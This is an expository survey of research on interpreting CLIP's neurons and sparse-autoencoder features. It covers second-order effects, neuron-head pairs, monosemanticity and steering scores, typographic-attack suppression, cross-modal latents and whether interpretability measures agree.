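A ViT's neurons are in its MLPs, whose direct effects on the output hardly vary from image to image. Ordinary ablation fixes a neuron's activation at its average and lets the rest of the network run, so it should also capture the neuron's indirect effect, which is its effect through later layers. But many neurons encode the same concept, and the others can compensate when one is ablated, so a neuron's measured effect may be tiny even if its normal effect is large.

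Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore followed one particular route. A neuron writes to a token, a later attention head carries what it wrote to the class token, and from there it goes straight to the output. The sum over all such routes is the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\bigl(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\bigr)\bigl(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\bigr)$$

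The first bracket is a number that depends on the image $I$. It multiplies the activation $p$ of neuron $n$ at token $i$ by the attention $a$ that the later head gives that token. The second bracket is a vector that is the same for every image. It is the direction in which the neuron writes, $w^{l,n}$, after passing through the head's matrix and into the joint space. The neuron therefore has one fixed output direction for each later head, and the image determines how much of each to add. The formula leaves out routes through later MLPs and takes the attention weights as given, although neurons can change those too.

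The researchers compared the two kinds of effect in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, ablating all the layer's neurons at once:

| Effect | ImageNet accuracy after ablation | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The first principal component is the direction along which a neuron's effect varies most. Second-order effects are clearly larger and simpler by these measures. But the 29.6% comes from a calculation that doesn't let later layers adjust. When they do adjust, accuracy is still 52.3%, which better indicates how much CLIP depends on these neurons. The second-order figure is more useful for working out what a neuron normally contributes.

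### How simple a neuron's effect is

Gandelsman and colleagues approximate each neuron's second-order effect with a single direction in the joint space. That direction explains a little under half the variance, but ImageNet accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each neuron's effect with its approximation, one layer at a time. The unexplained variance may cancel out over many neurons, or it may concern things that ImageNet classification doesn't test.

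They also describe the effects as significant for under 2% of images, but this figure depends on a cut-off they chose. For each neuron, they separated the 100 images with the largest effects from the rest, and 100 is 2% of the roughly 5,000 images they used to compute averages. Ablating the effect on those 100 images reduced accuracy significantly, while ablating it on all the others did not. So a neuron's influence is concentrated in a few images, but the experiment doesn't show that the boundary is at 2%. This concentration helps justify labels based on top-activating images. Such labels fit weaker activations badly, but in this model the weaker effects seem to matter little for classification.

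To describe a neuron's direction in words, the researchers approximated it as a weighted sum of text vectors, with negative weights allowed. The paper lists four texts per neuron. Some are easy to interpret, such as "snowy" and "frost" for neuron 4 in layer 9, though that neuron also gets "closings" and "advent". It took 128 texts per neuron to approach the original accuracy, so the four listed texts are only a partial description.

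Neuron 2914 in the same layer has "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" as its top words, and its strongest images include both cars and boats. The descriptions matched to it from a pool of longer ones mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The motorhome and the dog don't fit a single meaning such as luxury. Gandelsman and colleagues call the neuron polysemantic, and they found many like it. CLIP misclassified about 5 to 23 of every 100 images built from such overlaps, depending on the pair of classes.

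### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP's ResNets

All these neurons belong to ViTs, while Goh and colleagues found theirs in ResNets. Bu and Gandelsman went back to that family with OpenAI's RN50x16 and RN50x64, larger relatives of the RN50x4 that the 2021 team studied most. They looked at the same place, the final convolutional layer, where every neuron reaches the output through the heads of the attention pooling. Splitting a neuron's contribution by head gives neuron-head pairs:

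$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Bigl(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i^n(I)\Bigr)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_i^n$ is neuron $n$'s activation at location $i$, $a_i^h$ is head $h$'s attention to that location, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector for that neuron and head.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction per neuron-head pair keeps all of RN50x16's 70.7% ImageNet accuracy. This follows from the formula, since each pair can only contribute some amount of its own fixed vector. One direction per neuron gives 66.9%, and even four give only 70.0%, because a neuron in this layer pushes the output in different directions depending on which heads attend to it. A single label for what the neuron adds would therefore leave something out. A small share of the pairs accounts for most of the accuracy, which fell by about five points when a fixed 20% of them were kept intact and the rest were mean-ablated.

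The pairs sometimes separate a neuron's concept into narrower ones. Neuron 624 in RN50x16 contributes most to pictures of butterflies. Paired with head 21, it contributes most to pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. By the formula, a pair's contribution is large only when the head attends to the places where the neuron is active, which may be why different heads can pick out different butterfly pictures. Bu and Gandelsman looked for more cases in six neurons, drawn at random from thirty whose directions matched some English word well. ChatGPT compared the top images and proposed sub-concepts, and the researchers then checked about five of the 48 pairs for each neuron. They found several sub-concepts in each of the six neurons.

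Automatic text labels miss these distinctions. The top words for the butterfly-clothing pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and none of them refers to clothes. Far more pairs than neurons have very similar top images, but many pairs are still polysemantic. Bu and Gandelsman describe sub-concepts that are narrower subjects, and did not test whether different heads carry a multimodal neuron's responses to photographs, drawings and written words.

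## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Splitting neurons by attention head gave narrower units, but many of those were still polysemantic. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons, instead of assuming that the neuron is the right unit.

### Why look for directions

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. A vector of 768 numbers allows only 768 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly and so interfere with each other, but the interference stays small if only a few concepts are present in an image.

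Under superposition, each neuron contributes to many directions, so it looks polysemantic when inspected alone. Goh's team suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco with a direction rather than a single neuron, which also fits this idea.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector $x$ from inside CLIP, turns it into a longer list of latents $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

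$$z=\sigma\bigl(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

The encoder $W_{enc}$ gives each latent a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{dec}$ is one latent's direction, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training needs no labels because the only aim is to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using few latents.

The main versions differ in how they keep $z$ sparse. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty on the size of the latents:

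$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active, so the SAE underestimates how strongly a concept is present. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores for each image and needs no penalty, but it allows the same number of latents for a photo of a blank wall as for one of a street market. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per image across a batch, so a complex image can use more latents than a simple one.

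Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, order their latents by training nested sets of them to rebuild $x$. One design divides the latents into fixed groups and trains the first group to rebuild $x$ alone, the first two groups to rebuild it together, and so on. Another design rebuilds $x$ several times with increasing $k$ and adds up the errors, so that the strongest few latents for each image have to give a rough version of $x$.

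An invented example shows how to edit a vector with an SAE. Suppose the "beach" direction is (1, 0, 0), the "written word" direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the SAE describes an image as

$$x=2\times\text{beach}+1\times\text{written word}+\text{error}$$

If the error, which is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, is (0, 0, 0.1), then $x$ is (2.6, 0.8, 0.1). Setting the second latent to zero leaves 2 × beach + error, which is (2, 0, 0.1). Setting the second coordinate of $x$ to zero would instead give (2.6, 0, 0.1), which still has part of the written word in the first coordinate. Passing on only the SAE's reconstruction would also remove the error, so the edit would change more than the chosen latent.

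### Patches, class token and final vector

An SAE's latents can represent different things depending on which CLIP vectors it is trained on. Latents trained on patch tokens can pick out something in one part of an image. Chiaburu and colleagues credit the teams of Samuel Stevens and Hyesu Lim with proposing patch-level SAEs for this purpose. The class token gives one vector per image, which contains the information CLIP has gathered by that layer. CLIP's final vector is in the joint image-text space, so an SAE trained there can also process captions.

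Patches and class tokens activate different numbers of latents. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. In one trained on all the tokens of the first layer, a patch activated roughly 300 to 700 latents, with the highest counts near the centre of the image. The class token activated few latents in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 activate about 20 to 50 latents per token, though such counts also depend on how strongly each SAE's training penalises activity.

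### Whether latents are cleaner than neurons

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues tested whether each latent responds to one kind of thing. They ran ImageNet pictures through OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336px and trained SAEs on the class tokens from four layers and on the final vectors. About 20 latents were active per image, and the dictionaries had 1 to 64 times as many latents as the original vector had coordinates.

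Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other. A separate image network, DINOv2, supplies the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$, and the unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, supply the weights:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The paper's text describes a weighted average, but its formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. The reported scores only make sense as a weighted average.

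For the final vectors, the original coordinates averaged 0.0135. A Matryoshka SAE with the same number of units averaged 0.16, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units. An SAE with four times as many units averaged 0.23. The size of the gap depends on the network used to measure similarity. With CLIP ViT-B, the averages were 0.48 for the coordinates and 0.62 for the larger SAE.

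This baseline is weak. The paper calls the original units neurons, but they are coordinates of the class token or the final vector, whereas Gandelsman's team studied MLP units and Goh's team studied ResNet channels. These coordinates take positive and negative values, so after rescaling, most images probably get a middling weight. If so, a coordinate's score is close to the average similarity between any two ImageNet pictures, whatever its strongest images have in common. That would explain why the coordinates' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0002. A latent, by contrast, is zero for most images, so they don't count toward its average.

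The user study, with 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of units, gives better support for the score itself. Participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit in a pair and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score therefore largely matches human judgments of how focused the top images are. But the pairs mixed latents with original coordinates, and the study did not report separately how often people preferred the latents.

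### Steering CLIP with latents

A latent whose top images are similar may still have little effect on the output, so Joseph and colleagues tested the effect of changing latents. They used a ReLU SAE with 49,152 latents on layer 11 of ViT-B/32, the last layer in their numbering. They set the activation of one latent at a time to 150 on all patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities over 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score sums the squared changes over the words. It is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and about $1/n$ if it spreads evenly over $n$ words.

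Of 12,000 latents sampled, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, meaning they concentrated the probability on about ten words or fewer. Around 100 put nearly all of it on a single concept, such as "dragon". A similar share of the original units were steerable, but a 25% sample of them reached only about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 for a 25% sample of latents. Some of this advantage comes from the SAE having 64 latents for every original coordinate. As Joseph and colleagues acknowledge, an activation of 150 may also be far outside the range that real images produce, so a latent's effect on CLIP in this experiment may differ from its normal effect.

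Their defence against typographic attacks is a more practical test. They looked for latents in the last layer that were more active when ImageNet-100 pictures had misleading words pasted on them, and added others with similar directions. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points but improved it on three sets of attacked images. The comparison method, Defense-Prefix, inserts a learned token before the class name in the text and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

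| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing a small set of latents weakens the attack with little loss of performance. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance is less clearly supported, because the SAE alone beats Defense-Prefix on only one benchmark, by one point. As with the reading heads, the suppression result doesn't show that any latent links a picture of a thing to its written name.

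Removing backgrounds worked less well. On Waterbirds, suppressing background latents raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% at best, though it reached 36.6% when the researchers let accuracy in other groups fall by up to four points.

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that uses a CLIP image encoder. They inserted an SAE trained on tokens from layer 22, with 64 times as many latents as each token has coordinates, and set one latent to the same value on every token. Raising a "pencil" latent turned a love poem into a poem about pencils, and pushing a "knife" latent below zero made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a cutting board.

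They also raised the activations of 1,000 latents, one at a time, while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. The similarity between that word and the images that most activated the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet pictures averaged 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering usually moved the answer well towards the intended concept without changing LLaVA's weights.

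### Hierarchical SAEs

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted an SAE that rebuilds CLIP's vectors more accurately than TopK and uses fewer latents than ReLU. They trained on the final vectors of ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 for images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. Their Matryoshka SAE adds up reconstruction errors for $k$ = 64, 128 and so on. One version weights all the errors equally and another gives more weight to small $k$. These are the results on ImageNet for ViT-L/14 with 6,144 latents:

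| SAE | Latents at zero | Variance not rebuilt | Latents passing all naming checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ($\lambda=0.003$) | 64.9% | 0.4% | 29 |
| TopK ($k=64$) | 95.0% | 17.2% | 238 |
| TopK ($k=256$) | 90.0% | 1.1% | 134 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 125 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small $k$ | 82.9% | 0.7% | 140 |

The Matryoshka versions reach a good compromise, but they are not very sparse. With 82.9% of latents at zero, about 1,050 are active for a typical image, which is more than the 768 numbers in the original vector and too many to read as a short list of concepts.

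The last column counts latents with a convincing one-word name. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared each latent's direction with the text vectors of a large vocabulary. A name had to be similar enough to the latent and at least twice as similar as the next-best name, and each latent could keep only one. In the better Matryoshka version, 140 latents (2.3%) passed, and doubling or quadrupling the dictionary lowered the number slightly. They caution that the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue" and "bleu", which can make a good name fail the comparison with the next-best one. The sparser TopK SAE with $k=64$ had more nameable latents than the Matryoshka version, although its reconstruction was worse.

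There is also little evidence that the hierarchy matches human categories. Zaigrajew and colleagues showed that reconstruction keeps improving as they add latents from strongest to weakest. This shows that the latents have an order of importance, but not that "dog" comes under "animal". Pach and colleagues tested categories directly by training a Matryoshka SAE on species photographs. They matched the sizes of its five groups of latents to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the species tree. Latents in later groups should respond to species more closely related to each other. On average they did, but the trend was slight and the second group didn't follow it.

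### Latents for images and latents for text

Matryoshka latent 3552 is named "smile". It activates most strongly on images of smiling people and captions that mention smiles, so it is a cross-modal feature, even though the SAE was trained only on images.

Most latents seem not to be like this. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on image and caption vectors from CLIP and three other models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each latent they computed the share of its average activation that comes from images:

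$$\text{modality score}=\frac{\text{mean activation on images}}{\text{mean activation on images}+\text{mean activation on text}}$$

In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. Weighting latents by how active they are makes the split more extreme. The paper's histograms clearly show that most latents fire for only one modality, but it gives no overall percentage.

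That looks odd for a model trained to match images with captions. It happens partly because image vectors and text vectors sit in separate regions of the joint space, where matching pairs are only closer together than mismatched ones. Some latents just mark which region a vector is in. Many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, fire for only images or only text even though their directions hardly distinguish the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off in the encoder. For example, with invented numbers, if surfboard photos give a latent a score of 0.30, surfboard captions give it 0.25, and the cut-off is 0.28, the latent will fire only for the photos.

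The same concept can also have one direction for images and another for text. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues scored each image latent and text latent by how often they are active together on matching inputs, multiplied by how closely their directions align. An image latent for surfboards was linked with a cluster of text latents for related descriptions. CLIP can therefore match a photo to its caption even when the two share no active latent.

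### Making the features cross-modal

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* that the split between image and text latents is partly a product of SAE training. They prove that if the vectors for matching images and captions are positively aligned and a fully split dictionary can reconstruct them, there is also a dictionary in which each image shares a latent with its caption. This dictionary needs only one more active latent per vector. However, it may need up to one new entry for every image–caption pair, so the proof does not show that a compact set of shared concepts exists.

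Their remedy trains on matching pairs and adds a cost that depends on both sets of latents, $z$ for the image and $w$ for the caption:

$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If an image and its caption each activate one latent at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the latents differ and about 1.41 when they are the same. Training also masks the same random latents for both, which encourages them to use latents from the same set.

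To test how much alignment survives, Kaushik and colleagues classified images using only the latents. On ImageNet, with CLIP ViT-B/16 and 8,192 latents, a TopK SAE got 30.3% right and the new method got 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's original vectors. The new method therefore still loses nearly half of the original accuracy. In a fully split dictionary, no image would share a latent with any class name, so even the TopK result shows that the split is incomplete.

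*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff et al., 2026) trains a new CLIP with sparse outputs instead of using SAEs. It keeps the contrastive objective but widens the final vector of a ViT-L/14 from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applies a ReLU, so that no number is negative. An image and a caption can therefore get a positive score only from features that are active in both, so training directly favors cross-modal features.

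Qin and colleagues' approach seems to work. In the sparser of their two models, where about 0.5% of features are active at a time, most features respond to both images and text, as they already did after 1% of training. The less sparse model scored 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It did slightly better on average over six related benchmarks but worse at matching pictures with captions (43.7% against 45.5% for ranking the right picture first). They note that the wider output adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, so they can't say how much of the performance comes from sparsity.

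Of the features in these studies, this model's "dog" and "cat" features most resemble the multimodal neurons found in 2021. The images that activate them most strongly include realistic photos, logos and written text, and the matching words also activate them through the text encoder. However, these are selected examples from a model trained to have sparse features, and Qin and colleagues say that such findings don't transfer directly to ordinary CLIP.

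### Why image-only latents don't refute multimodal neurons

Goh's definition of a multimodal neuron concerns only images, including pictures of words, whereas the modality score from Papadimitriou and colleagues compares images with captions. A latent that fires for photos of spiders, cartoon spiders and the painted word "spider", but for no caption, would be multimodal by Goh's definition but get a modality score of 1, which means image-only. Conversely, a latent could fire for photos of spiders and captions about them but not for the painted word.

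The two findings also concern different parts of CLIP, since Goh's neurons come before the joint space and the modality scores describe directions within it. A proper test of whether SAE latents are multimodal in the way Goh's neurons are would show each latent the same concept as a photograph, a drawing and a written word. None of these SAE studies ran this test across a whole dictionary.

### Do the interpretability scores agree?

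Retraining an SAE is one way to check whether its latents depend on a particular training run. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SigLIP2, changing only the random initialization. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16 across all latents, but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which carry about 99% of the total activation. Common concepts such as "red" reappeared reliably, while rare ones such as "yaks" often did not, even when they were interpretable.

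In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues asked whether different measures of interpretability agree. They adapted a test used for language models. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid over an image. A language model uses these descriptions and a latent's activations for five images to propose a concept, then uses the concept to predict the latent's activations for another five strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the images show.

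They compared this score with the monosemanticity score and five other measures over 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. The two scores designed to capture interpretability did not correlate noticeably with each other or with the other measures. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. Every combination achieved high reconstruction accuracy, but this was little help in predicting either interpretability score.

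The SAEs were trained on patches, using DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary ViT as the image models, not OpenAI's CLIP. SigLIP is the most similar to CLIP, since it also learns to match images with text. The human check was small, with 16 people and two latents, "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, scores from people and from the language model correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The comparison between measures used averages over whole SAEs, so two measures could still agree about which latents within one SAE are the clearest.
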